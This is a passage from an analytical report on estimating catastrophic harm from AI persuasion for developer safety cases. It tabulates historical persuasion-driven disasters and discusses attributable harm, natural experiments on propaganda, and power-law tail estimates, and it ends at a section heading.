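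| Shakahola, Kenya | 2021–23 | 446 deaths | 314 (convictions) to 448, with hundreds missing | allAfrica; IBTimes UK | Narrow, middle, broad |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Tokyo subway | 1995 | 13 deaths | 5,800 to 6,252 injured | PSIA; UPI | Middle, broad |
| Xhosa cattle-killing | 1856–57 | About 40,000 deaths | Census fall of 79,000 includes migrants | Peires | Broad; narrow if the king's part is ignored |
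| Taiping rebellion, China | 1850–64 | At least 20 million deaths | Up to more than 70 million | Platt; Cao | Middle, broad |
| Genocide in Rwanda | 1994 | About 800,000 deaths | 500,000 to more than 1 million | UN inquiry; Des Forges; Rwandan government | Broad |
| AIDS denial, South Africa | 2000–05 | More than 330,000 deaths | 343,000 for 1999–2007 | Chigwedere and colleagues; Nattrass | Broad |
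| Madoff | to 2008 | $17–20 billion of principal | $3–6 billion after recoveries; $65 billion as stated | Court-appointed trustee | Broad |
| Albanian pyramid schemes | 1996–97 | $1.2 billion owed; about 2,000 deaths | No range | Jarvis (IMF) | Middle, broad |
| OneCoin | from 2014 | More than $4 billion | No range | US Department of Justice | Middle, broad |
| False Associated Press tweet | 2013 | $136 billion for a few minutes | Close to zero lasting loss | Reuters | Narrow, middle, broad, if the stolen account is ignored |

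Under the narrow rule, three events each killed several times more than 50 people. The death toll at Jonestown was about eighteen times the statutory number, and those deaths occurred in one evening. A developer therefore cannot argue from even the most favourable reading of history that persuasion stays below 50 deaths. Shakahola might fall outside the statutes because its victims died over more than two years, which a court might not call a single incident. That exception would not cover Jonestown or Kanungu, where the fire alone killed at least 330 people.

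Buhl and colleagues use a sample threshold of 1,000 deaths, which falls within the range of estimates for Uganda. The narrow record contains one event of that size if the high estimate is right, and otherwise none. The exact toll will probably never be known, because it depends on how many bodies burned to ash in a church in 2000.

The narrow record stays below only one of the three thresholds, OpenAI's older one, which is set at thousands of deaths. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that threshold is about twice the Jonestown death toll. The European Code's safety margin and any correction for a model's larger audience must both fit within that factor of two.

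Even this result depends on how the Xhosa cattle-killing is classified. Nongqawuse had no army, state or fortune, and the owners who killed their herds had only ordinary means. The narrow list excludes the case because King Sarhili backed her, and his word carried weight that hers did not. That reason is defensible, but a sizeable minority of owners refused to kill their cattle, which suggests that the king could not simply compel them and that many of those who obeyed believed the prophecy. Including the case would raise the narrow list's maximum from about 1,000 deaths to about 40,000, above every threshold that any company has stated as a number of lives.

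Under the middle rule, the Taiping rebellion raises the maximum to at least 20 million deaths, about 10,000 times the lower end of OpenAI's threshold. Widening the rule again adds Rwanda and South Africa, but those events were much smaller, so the maximum within this table does not change. The ceiling depends mostly on whether followers could form an army for the persuader. The list of events can't settle that question, so a developer has to answer it with an argument about the length of the deployment window.

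The financial losses are more favourable to the developer. OneCoin, Madoff and, narrowly, the Albanian schemes exceed $1 billion, but nothing in the table comes near a lasting loss of hundreds of billions. Madoff's principal would have to be ten times larger to reach $200 billion, and the only loss above $100 billion was recovered within minutes. But a safety case that treated fraud purely as a financial risk would have overlooked about 2,000 deaths in Albania.

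### Events missing from the record

An analyst can only count events that somebody discovered. The Ugandan sect had already buried 444 people at four houses before the fire, including one near a police post in a suburb of Kampala. Police found the graves because the fire prompted them to search. If the leaders had not burned the church, the dead might have been known only as missing relatives in scattered villages. At Shakahola, the deaths began in 2021, but the searches did not begin until March 2023, after a man reported that members of his family had not come home. allAfrica reports that Kenya's ombudsman found officials had ignored warnings throughout that time.

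Undiscovered events would surely not change a ceiling in the millions, because a ceiling depends only on the worst events and those are the hardest to hide. But the narrow maximum is about 1,000 deaths, and two sects within living memory each concealed more than 400 bodies. An undiscovered event somewhat larger than Jonestown is therefore not far-fetched, especially in a century or region with few police and no newspapers.

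Early counts also tend to run low. The Shakahola death toll rose from 95 to over 429 during the Senate inquiry alone, according to Mzalendo's *Hansard Summary*. Fifteen years after the Tokyo attack, police raised the death toll from 12 to 13 and the number of injured by more than a thousand. The earlier injury estimate came from fire department records of people taken to hospital, according to UPI. An analyst who builds a list from press reports of the first weeks will understate the tolls of several events, especially recent ones.

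Some deaths caused by persuasion can't be counted by exhuming bodies. In South Africa, people were dying of AIDS in any case, so researchers had to estimate how many the drugs would have saved by modeling a policy that never happened. Smaller campaigns against a treatment or a vaccine seldom get such a study, so their victims appear in the statistics for the disease but not in any list of persuasion-driven events.

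Failed plots are missing for a different reason, which is that their toll was low or zero. Aum's leader wanted to hasten Armageddon and overthrow the government, according to ABC News, and his followers released sarin in five train cars at rush hour. They were fully persuaded by the time they boarded the trains, but the gas was impure. The table therefore lists 13 deaths for an attack that might have killed hundreds or thousands with a purer batch.

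Berdes and colleagues record that a Jonestown defector swore in June 1978, five months before the deaths, that the community had practised mass suicide. Each rehearsal would have been a success for the persuader, with no deaths to record. Such near misses are evidence of what persuasion can bring people to attempt, but a list of completed disasters leaves them out.

Fame also distorts the list. Nine journalists travelled with Congressman Ryan to Guyana, and a committee of the US Congress investigated his death. Shakahola had no such visitor, and by October 2026 the authorities had identified only 34 of the 443 bodies and body parts in the mortuary.

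Some large cases rarely come up in English-language discussions. In 1905 a spirit medium named Kinjikitile persuaded people in German East Africa that sacred water would protect them from bullets. The Maji Maji rising that followed, and the famine that German troops caused in suppressing it, killed between 75,000 and 300,000 people by the usual estimates. The table also omits a much smaller case that just crosses the statutory threshold, the Order of the Solar Temple, which lost 53 members in Switzerland and Canada in October 1994.

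These gaps can make a tail estimate too high or too low. Half of the table's eight deadly events killed tens of thousands of people or more, but that share is not evidence about persuasion-driven events in general, because events of that size are the ones people remember. Suppose ten events had actually killed more than 50 people each, and one of them, or 10%, had killed more than 1,000. An analyst who didn't know about five of the smaller events would calculate 20%, and the estimate for a model would be twice as high as it should be. If the analyst instead missed the one large event, the share would be zero.

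An analyst can reduce the first error by setting a minimum size and searching systematically for events above it, in local newspapers and court records as well as English-language histories. If the minimum were low, the search would have to cover failed prophets and small frauds. A higher minimum makes the search easier but leaves very few events. With a minimum of 500 deaths, only two events in the table qualify under the narrow rule.

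## How much of the harm persuasion caused

About 1.76 million people died of AIDS in South Africa between 2000 and 2005, according to yearly figures from UNAIDS. Most of them would have died whatever President Mbeki had believed about HIV. The figure of 330,000 deaths from AIDS denial is an estimate of how many deaths his government's policy caused. Most of the other totals in the historical record, such as the 800,000 deaths in Rwanda, count everyone who died. An analyst who uses those totals to measure persuasion has to ask how many of the people would have died anyway.

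### Harm that would not have happened otherwise

Write D for the harm that an event did, and D₀ for the harm that analysts would expect over the same period without the persuasion. The attributable harm is the difference:

A = D − D₀

Analysts often express the harm caused by persuasion as a share of the total harm, A/D. In the South African case, the share is about 19%. For a sect whose members would otherwise have lived ordinary lives, the harm expected without persuasion (D₀) is close to zero, so the share is close to 100%.

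Nobody can observe D₀, so the analyst has to decide what would have taken the persuasion's place. If a government had shut down a propaganda station, another station might have taken over its audience. The answer also depends on how much persuasion the analyst removes, which could be one broadcast or everything a movement ever told its followers.

Attributable harm also includes cases that Clymer and colleagues' test of causation would miss. Under that test, an AI system causes a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it. Suppose a war kills 500,000 people, and propaganda accounts for 50,000 of those deaths. The war would have been a catastrophe without the propaganda, so by that test the propaganda did not cause one, even though 50,000 people died because of it.

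### The persuasion rate

Economists who study advertising and election campaigns have a standard measure of how well a message works. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, define the persuasion rate as the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who receive a message and would not otherwise have done what it urges:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C)/(e_T − e_C) × 1/(1 − y_0)

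The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the group that the persuader targets, and C is a comparison group.
- y_T and y_C are the shares of each group that do what the message urges.
- e_T and e_C are the shares of each group that receive the message.
- y_0 is the share that would do it if there were no message. Where researchers cannot observe y_0, they use y_C instead.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that urges people to vote. Turnout is 81% in the target group and 80% in the comparison group, which looks like a feeble result. But only 10% of the target group received the mailing, and only 20% of people were not going to vote anyway. If nobody in the comparison group received it, then:

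f = 100 × 0.01/0.10 × 1/0.20 = 50

The mailing persuaded half of the people it could have persuaded, but it accounts for only one vote in 81, so the attributable share of turnout is about 1.2%.

A low persuasion rate can account for a large share of violence, because so few people would commit it unprompted. Suppose one person in 1,000 would join an attack without any encouragement. A broadcast then reaches everybody and persuades one in 1,000 of the rest. The persuasion rate is only 0.1%, but the number of attackers roughly doubles, so about half of the violence is attributable to the broadcast. A developer therefore cannot argue from a low persuasion rate alone that persuasion would cause little harm.

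The rates in the survey come from requests much milder than a call to kill. Canvassers who went door to door in New Haven before a 1998 election had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, compared with 1.0% for mailed cards, and partisan news coverage usually persuaded between 10% and 20% of the people it could have persuaded. Even these figures may be too high, since *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a later paper, concludes that the usual formula often overstates the true causal rate.

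### Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment

The most careful estimate of how much persuasion contributed to mass killing concerns Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the Rwandan station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi in 1994. The station's founders probably placed its transmitters where they expected a receptive audience, so simply comparing villages with and without reception would be misleading. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) instead uses differences in reception caused by hills that block the signal, because whether a hill stands between a village and a transmitter has little to do with how the villagers feel about their neighbours.

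He used radio engineers' software to predict reception in every 90-metre square of the country. He then compared villages within the same commune, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. To measure violence, he counted the people local courts later prosecuted. About 77,000 faced charges of organised violence, mostly as militia members, and about 433,000 were charged as individuals.

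Across 1,065 villages, full reception of RTLM was associated with 62–69% more prosecutions than no reception. Radio Rwanda, a national station with much less extreme content, had no such effect, so access to radio itself does not explain the result. Many villages had poor reception or none, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused 9.9% of all participation, or about 51,000 of the people prosecuted.

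He attributes 6.5% of individual violence and 29% of militia violence to the station. Of the estimated 22,000 people who joined militias because of the broadcasts, only 6,000 did so because their own village had reception. The other 16,000 joined through spillovers from places with reception within 10 kilometres of their village. In interviews with other researchers, killers similarly described militiamen arriving from the surrounding hills to lead the larger attacks. A study of only the places with reception would have missed nearly three-quarters of the station's effect on the militias.

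Participation does not measure deaths directly. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, 10% of a conservative toll of 500,000 would be about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. Militia members probably killed far more people each than other participants did. If militias had done all the killing, the estimate would be 29% of 500,000, or 145,000 deaths. The true figure could well lie between the two.

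### Objections to the Rwandan estimate

Before this estimate appeared, the political scientist Scott Straus had rejected the common view that RTLM's broadcasts were a primary cause of the genocide. For *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (Straus, 2007), he examined who could hear the station, when it broadcast and what it said, and interviewed perpetrators. According to The Atlantic's *Kenyan Trial Asks, Can Journalism Be a War Crime?*, he concluded that the broadcasts' impact was at worst "second-order". He gave more weight to local leaders who recruited people face to face. In a 2019 version of the article, he accepts that the radio had "marginal and conditional effects" and set off certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital.

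The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Even if RTLM caused 10% of participation, most perpetrators would probably say that radio was not why they joined. The spillovers also fit Straus's account, in which a few hardliners heard the broadcasts and then recruited their neighbours in person.

Straus argues, more fundamentally, that the broadcasts mattered only because violence was already under way. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a blog post about an early draft of the terrain study, notes that this kind of estimate cannot disprove this. All the villages in the comparison lived through the same war under the same government, so the study cannot be used to estimate what RTLM would have done in a country at peace.

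In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), Gordon Danning argues that researchers should not use the ability to receive a station as a measure of listening to it unless they know how people in that place use the media. Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on listening, and radio ownership in the communes he studied averaged 34% in 1991. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation that carries a summary of Danning's article, also stresses that the genocide took place during a civil war, in conditions that scholars have long seen as favourable to mass violence.

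Yanagizawa-Drott does not appear to have published a reply, but his article contains part of an answer. If reception measured listening imprecisely, the random error would normally make the estimated effect too small. A sceptic still has to explain why villages in view of an RTLM transmitter had more prosecutions than villages behind a hill, and why reception of Radio Rwanda made no difference.

Danning's objection is harder to answer on how the effect worked. If only a third of households had a radio, a rise in participation of more than 60% means that people listened together, passed the message on, or were unusually easy to persuade. Without listening figures, nobody can estimate e_T and e_C, so an analyst can't calculate a persuasion rate for RTLM to compare with a model's.

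The estimate may also be too low because it relies on prosecutions. If the broadcasts led to more Tutsi deaths, fewer witnesses would have survived to accuse anyone in villages with good reception. A survey of about 2,400 households, which did not depend on the courts, found that mothers in villages with RTLM reception had lost more of their children. The difference was mostly among sons, which fits a genocide that targeted men and boys. However, the survey could not separate killings from other deaths, and it left out families in which nobody survived.

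### The same radio, with opposite effects

Germany provides a different kind of natural experiment because the content of radio broadcasts changed while the transmitters stayed in place. German radio was largely apolitical until 1929, then favoured the democratic government and gave the Nazis no airtime until Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took control of it. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov et al., 2015) compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with stronger and weaker signals.

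Radio reduced the Nazi vote in the election of September 1930. The Nazis won 18.2%, and Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3% without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9%, against an estimated 41.0% without radio. Much of Germany is flat, so hills alone did not create enough variation in reception, and the study also had to rely on distance from the transmitters. This makes it less like a random experiment than the Rwandan study. The reversal in 1933 is still good evidence that radio affected the vote, because the effect of a fixed difference between districts would not have reversed when the programmes changed.

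Assuming four voters listened to each licensed radio set, the persuasion rates were 36.8% for the message against extremists in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazi message in 1933. Adena and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because people could follow the first message by staying at home, while following the second required voting for the Nazi Party.

The broadcasts accounted for a much larger share of new party members than of votes. They added 2.9 percentage points to the Nazi vote share in March 1933, about 7% of the Nazi vote. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of new party memberships in the first two months of Nazi radio to the broadcasts. An analyst who assumed the same share for membership as for votes would have underestimated the effect on membership by a factor of eight or nine.

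Propaganda can also backfire. In places with a long history of anti-Semitism, radio increased the number of Jews deported before 1942, often after neighbours had denounced them, but it reduced that number in places where anti-Semitism had historically been low. A national average would obscure both effects, so it would be of little use to an assessor considering an audience that was mostly hostile or mostly sympathetic.

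None of these figures measures what share of the deaths the Nazis later caused was due to persuasion. The Nazis' nationalist allies won 8% in March 1933, so without the extra 2.9 points the two parties would have had about 49% between them instead of 52%. Losing that majority might have greatly changed what followed, or not changed it at all. Hitler was already chancellor, his government had arrested Communist leaders, and he later gained dictatorial powers with votes from a third party. An analyst can measure a small effect on an election precisely without knowing how many deaths to attribute to it.

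*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) is a similar study of social media and a much smaller harm, attacks on refugees in Germany. It tracked the attacks week by week. When anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks rose more in towns where more people used social media than in otherwise similar towns. This gap narrowed during Facebook and internet outages, which suggests that the posts contributed to the attacks and didn't only reflect the public mood. Like the Rwandan study, this one compares places that shared the same national events, so it measures how far social media spread hostility but doesn't measure how much of that hostility originally came from persuasion.

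### Persuading the person who decides

When persuasion works through a single decision-maker, the analyst can't compare places that were exposed to it with places that weren't, and has to model the decision that the person would otherwise have made. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) does this by multiplying each year's AIDS deaths by the difference between the share of patients that South Africa could have treated and the share that it did treat.

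"Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa" assumes that treatment could have grown from 5% of patients in 2000 to 50% in 2005. In 2004, about 10% of patients received the drugs, when 40% could have, and 320,000 people died of AIDS. Multiplying those deaths by the 30-point gap gives an estimated 96,000 that treatment could have prevented. The total for the six years is 334,300.

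The total depends heavily on what South Africa could have achieved. If coverage had reached only 40% by 2005, the figure would fall to 226,800, and if it had reached 70%, the figure would rise to 503,300. Neighbouring Botswana reached 85%, so 50% is a cautious assumption. Nattrass based her estimate of 343,000 on the Western Cape, a province that had defied national policy and provided the drugs. She calculated how many people would have lived if the whole country had kept pace with it, as AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* reports. The two methods give similar answers, which is reassuring, although they cover different years.

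Both estimates measure the effect of the government's policy. To estimate the effect of persuasion, an analyst also needs the probability that the dissidents' arguments changed the government's decision. If the government had a 50% chance of delaying treatment without those arguments, the expected harm attributable to them falls by half, to about 167,000 deaths.

Cost is a weak alternative explanation for the delay, because the government restricted the use of a drug that the manufacturer had offered free and obstructed a $72 million grant to one province. The dissidents' arguments therefore probably mattered, though no study has quantified how much.

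### Two opposite errors

Attributing every death in the Rwandan genocide to the radio station RTLM overstates its effect roughly tenfold if the estimate that it caused 9.9% of participation is right and deaths were proportional to participation. The army, the militias and the government's orders would still have existed without the station.

It is the opposite error to conclude that persuasion caused only 9.9% of the genocide. That figure covers one station, RTLM. It leaves out the local leaders who recruited men in their communities through persuasion as well as orders and threats. It also leaves out any influence RTLM had on the whole country at once. If the broadcasts emboldened organisers in Kigali who then sent militias everywhere, violence would have risen in every village, and a comparison between villages could not detect that.

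The German case shows that a figure for one channel can badly misstate the effect of persuasion as a whole. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930, when the party had no airtime and radio broadcasts were turning voters against it. The party campaigned through rallies, speeches and newspapers. Anyone who measured political persuasion in those two years by radio alone would conclude that persuasion had reduced the Nazi vote.

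A capable language model can write speeches, answer doubters' questions in private and coach recruiters, so it resembles a whole campaign more than a single radio station. The effect of one channel is therefore a poor guide to what the model might do, even when researchers have measured that effect well.

### When several causes work together

Attributable shares do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose a massacre that kills 100 people needs both a speech and a delivery of guns. Removing either would prevent all 100 deaths, so each has an attributable share of 100%, and the shares add up to 200%. Now suppose two agitators address the same crowd, and either one would have been enough to cause the massacre. Removing one of them saves nobody, so each has an attributable share of zero, even though removing both would have prevented the massacre.

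The agitators matter for a safety case because a model will often join human propagandists who are already at work. A developer could then say that each event would have happened without the model. To address this, the analyst can report two estimates, one of what would have happened if only the model had been silent and one of what would have happened if all the persuaders had been.

Jonestown is the hardest case in the historical record. Jim Jones persuaded people to join his church, then to move to a remote settlement in Guyana, and finally to drink poison. But armed guards stood by on the last evening, people had nowhere to go in the surrounding jungle, and roughly 300 of the 918 dead were children who could not have consented. DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude "outright coercion" from their definition of persuasion. An analyst using that definition might remove the children and all the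 adults who drank because they saw no way out. If half of the adults drank for that reason, about 300 deaths would remain attributable to persuasion.

That subtraction is a mistake if the question is what would have happened without Jones's persuasion. He had persuaded the guards to serve him and the residents to emigrate, which left them isolated. Parents and other followers gave the children the poison. Without his years of preaching, hardly any of these people would have been in Guyana, so nearly all 918 deaths are attributable to persuasion, including the children's, as at Shakahola.

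Some residents had grievances before they met Jones, and existing racism and poverty drew people to his church. These causes don't reduce the harm attributable to his persuasion, as long as they would not have led to the deaths without it. But they limit what an analyst can infer about audiences without such grievances.

In Rwanda, more of the coercion was independent of the broadcasts. The army and the militias killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide, so RTLM's listeners had good reason to believe it when it told them to kill or be killed. The 9.9% therefore includes the effect of a credible threat from people in power. A persuader without soldiers could achieve much less with the same words, and we cannot tell from the study how much less.

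A useful test is whether the persuader's own followers supplied the coercion, isolation or weapons. If they did, the persuasion caused the resulting deaths. If someone else did, the deaths show what persuasion can do with outside help, and the analyst has to ask whether a model's audience would have similar help.

### Which error is safe

When setting a severity ceiling, a developer can safely attribute every death to the persuader. D₀ cannot be less than zero, so an event's attributable harm can never exceed its full toll. Using the full toll may set the ceiling too high, but it cannot understate persuasion's share of the harm. Multiplying the Rwandan toll by 9.9% would lower the ceiling from 800,000 deaths to about 79,000, even though that percentage is for only one radio station.

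Counting only the share of deaths that persuasion caused would not help much. Jonestown would drop to the 50 deaths specified in the California and New York statutes, or below, only if persuasion caused no more than about 5.5% of the deaths there, and no plausible account puts the share that low. The statutes' "material contribution" standard also may not allow the discount.

Expected harm is the average harm over all outcomes, weighted by their probability, and it depends on how much of the harm is attributed to persuasion. Suppose a developer expects a model to cause 0.1 events in a deployment window, with an average toll of 1,000 deaths per event. Attributing all of the deaths to persuasion gives 100 expected deaths, while attributing 10% gives 10. An assessor who would tolerate 50 expected deaths would find the risk unacceptable in the first case and acceptable in the second.

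Overestimating how much of the harm persuasion caused is the safe error if the assessor only wants to know whether the harm is below a limit. But people also use expected-harm figures to compare risks and decide where to spend money on safety, and an estimate that is ten times too high misleads them. Adding that estimate to the expected harm from weapons or cyberattacks that contributed to the same events also counts deaths twice.

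Analysts should base the expected-harm estimate on their best figure for how much of the harm persuasion caused, and report the total harm as the high case. The harm caused through a single channel of persuasion can serve as the low case, but a developer relying on it would have to show that the model could not persuade people through any other channel.

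## From a list of past events to a ceiling or a tail estimate

A developer who sets a severity ceiling at the full toll of the worst past event attributes all of that harm to persuasion, which is a generous estimate. The ceiling can still be too low, because the next event may be worse than any on the list. The chance of this depends on how many events the list holds, and how much worse the event might be depends on how quickly events become rarer as their severity increases.

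### How often a record falls

Suppose an analyst has a list of n events and one more is about to happen. Assume only that the events are exchangeable, meaning that their sizes were equally likely to occur in any order. The largest of the n + 1 events is then as likely to be in one position as in any other, so the chance that it comes last is:

1/(n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the largest of n + m events is among the last m with probability m/(n + m). If the list has 20 events, the next one has a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of breaking the record, and the next 20 have a 50% chance of breaking it at least once.

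This result assumes that there are no ties but nothing else about how the sizes are distributed, so it applies to sect suicides, wars and rainstorms. It gives the chance before anyone looks at the sizes. An analyst could argue for a lower figure by showing that the current record was unusually large, but that would require knowing something about the distribution.

A developer that will tolerate only a small chance of breaking the record therefore needs a long list of past events. If it expects a model to cause 0.1 persuasion-driven events in the deployment window, that chance falls below 0.1% only when the list has at least 100 events. The table of past events has three under the narrow rule, which excludes persuaders and followers with an army, a state or a fortune.

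Exchangeability is a strong assumption when the new events come from an AI model and the old ones came from people. If the model persuades better than people do, a record becomes more likely. The assumption needs checking even among human events. If it holds, records should become rarer as a list grows, and the expected number in a list of n events is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, made this kind of check on 565 armed conflicts from the past 2,000 years, for which the expected number is about seven. The pattern of records appeared to fit the assumption.

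### How much larger the next record may be

To say anything about size, the analyst has to assume a shape for the exceedance curve, which gives the probability that an event is at least as large as any chosen level of harm. Researchers who study deadly events often use a power law. For events above some minimum size x_min, the curve is:

S(x) = (x/x_min)^(−α)

The tail exponent α measures how fast large events become rare. Doubling the size threshold halves the number of events above it if α is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if α is 2. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, use human height to illustrate how strange power laws are. If the heights of Americans followed one with roughly the real average, some 10,000 people would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

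Now suppose the worst event so far killed M people and a later event breaks that record. The chance that it is at least k times as large is:

P(X ≥ kM | X ≥ M) = S(kM)/S(M) = k^(−α)

Both M and x_min cancel, so the answer is the same whether the old record was 1,000 deaths or a million. The table applies the formula to a list of 20 events.

| Tail exponent α | Chance that a new record is at least 10 times the old one | Median size of a new record | Chance that the next 20 events break the record and the first to do so is at least 10 times larger |
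|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times the old one | 16% |
| 1 | 10% | 2 times | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 1.6 times | 1.6% |

The record under the narrow rule is about 1,000 deaths. If the exponent is 1, half of all new records would reach 2,000 deaths, where OpenAI's older threshold may begin.

### When the average is infinite

A tail estimate also affects expected harm. The average size of an event under a power law is α/(α − 1) times the minimum size, but only if α is greater than 1. At exactly 1, events of 50 to 500 deaths add as much to the average as events of 500 to 5,000 or of 5,000 to 50,000. The power law has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many such ranges and their sum is infinite. Below 1, each higher range adds more than the last.

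No real event can have an infinite death toll, because the number of people is finite. Capping the harm makes the average finite again, but the average may then depend heavily on the cap. Suppose every event kills at least 50 people, and any event that would exceed the cap is counted at the cap. With α at 1, the average is about 650 deaths if the cap is 8 million and about 1,000 if it is 8 billion. With α at 0.5, the same increase in the cap raises the average from about 40,000 to 1.3 million, although half of the events still kill fewer than 200 people.

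Cirillo and Taleb faced this problem with wars. They capped casualties at the world's population in 2015, 7.2 billion, and stretched the casualty scale so that the cap moved to infinity. They then fitted a standard unbounded curve and reversed the stretching to get the average in deaths, which they call the "shadow mean". They rescaled each war's deaths to today's population. For wars with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, the average in the data was 17.7 million, whereas the shadow mean was 36.9 million.

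The observed average was too low because the rarest and largest wars contribute much of the true average, and a finite record will usually contain too few of them. In a chapter of Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb put the true average at three or more times the observed one. They recommend estimating the tail exponent instead, because it is less noisy. A developer who calculated expected harm by averaging the tolls on a list would probably underestimate it for the same reason.

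### What the data on terrorism and war look like

Nobody appears to have published a fitted curve for persuasion-driven events, so a developer must either estimate an exponent from a new list or borrow one from research on similar events. Terrorism best matches the narrow rule, because small groups with few resources carry out most attacks. War is closer to the middle and broad rules, under which persuaders have or acquire armies.

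Clauset and colleagues used a database of attacks since 1968, in which 9,101 events had killed at least one person. A power law fitted the 547 attacks with 12 or more deaths. They report an exponent of 2.38 for the probability of an event of exactly a given size. The exponent for events of at least that size is one lower, so α is 1.38. An analyst who used 2.38 as α would underestimate the risk of large events, by a factor of 100 for events at least 100 times the minimum size.

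| Data | Source | Events in the fit | α, with standard error | Chance that a new record is at least 10 times the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, 12 or more deaths | Clauset and colleagues | 547 | 1.38 ± 0.06 | 4% |
| Terrorist attacks, 55 or more injuries | Clauset and colleagues | 259 | 1.46 ± 0.09 | 3% |
| Armed conflicts, 25,000 or more deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 331 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 22% |

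The average is finite for terrorism but, without a cap, would be infinite for war. The fitted curve implies that a future war that broke the Second World War's record of about 73 million deaths would have roughly a one in five chance of killing at least 730 million.

Disputed death tolls affect an exponent less than they affect a ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts, repeated this 100,000 times, and found that the fitted curve still had an infinite average in more than 99% of the samples. Choosing a different historical estimate for the Second World War barely changed the result. But a ceiling based on the Taiping rebellion would more than triple if the analyst used the highest estimate of its death toll instead of the lowest.

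### A test on the attacks of 11 September

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) uses a database that lists 2,749 deaths from the attacks in New York on 11 September 2001. The next deadliest attack in the data, a truck bombing in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500 people. If an analyst had taken the worst event on a list without the New York attacks as a ceiling, that ceiling would have been too low by a factor of more than five.

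Clauset and Woodard tested how well a tail estimate would have performed. They removed the New York attacks from the data, fitted curves to the rest, and calculated the chance of at least one event that large between 1968 and 2007. To allow for sampling error, they repeated the fit on thousands of resampled data sets. They also tried three types of curve, because they could not tell from the data which was right.

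- With a power law, the chance was 30%, or 35% if the minimum size was also estimated from the data.
- With a stretched exponential, whose tail falls off faster, it was 19%.
- With a log-normal curve, whose logarithm follows the familiar bell shape, it was 11%.

The estimates vary widely, and the 90% interval for the second power-law estimate runs from 18% to 67%. But none of the curves implied that the attacks were very unlikely. This is the best evidence here for preferring a tail estimate to a ceiling, since anyone using a tail estimate would have had warning of an event far larger than any other in the data.

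The choice of reference class matters as much as the choice of curve. International attacks, where the attacker and target come from different countries, made up 12% of the database. Clauset and Woodard's fit for these attacks corresponds to an α of about 0.93, low enough to make the average infinite. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset, 2009) notes that the power law holds within each type of weapon but not within each region or tactic. A developer could therefore obtain a more or less alarming exponent by changing which attacks count as comparable to persuasion.

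*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from past events alone. In their *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) point out that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a surprisingly smooth curve, even though each attack depends on chance circumstances. They take this as a sign that analysts can use frequent small events to estimate the probability of large ones.

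A tail estimate depends on the same kind of process producing events of every size. That is plausible for a sect that kills 400 people and one that kills 2,000, since both involve a leader, a committed community and a shared plan. It is much less plausible for a sect and a rebellion like the Taiping, whose leaders had an army by the time they caused most of the deaths. The death toll of a mass suicide doesn't measure how likely a congregation is to become an army. A curve fitted to sects may be reasonable for estimating the chance of a few thousand deaths, but it should not be trusted for estimating the chance of a million.

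### How little a short list can tell

The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events. Clauset and colleagues had 547 attacks, so their error was only 0.06. With 25 events and an estimate of 1, the error is 0.2, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4.

That interval is wide enough that a safety case can succeed or fail depending on which value the developer uses. Suppose the list contains events with at least 50 deaths, the developer expects 0.1 such events in the window, and a catastrophe means 2,000 deaths.

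| α | Share of events that kill at least 2,000 | Chance of a catastrophe in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 1.4 | 0.57% | 0.06% |

Only the last row meets a tolerance of 0.1%. The developer would have to report the whole interval, and most of it does not meet that tolerance. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the standard error halves only when the number of events quadruples, so reducing it to 0.1 would take 100 events.

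The standard error is also valid only if the analyst has chosen the right type of curve, knows where it begins and has a fair sample. Clauset and Woodard tested their method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. Its estimates were, on average, within a few per cent of that probability once there were about 100 events. The errors were larger for smaller samples, and an average is a poor guide to how far off any single estimate may be.

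The tail estimate is especially sensitive to missing small events. The three events under the narrow rule, with a minimum of 50 deaths, give an exponent α of about 0.4, which would make sect suicides more prone to extremes than wars. More likely, the list leaves out groups that lost 60 or 80 members. Adding them would raise the exponent, perhaps to near the figure for terrorism.

### The largest possible storm

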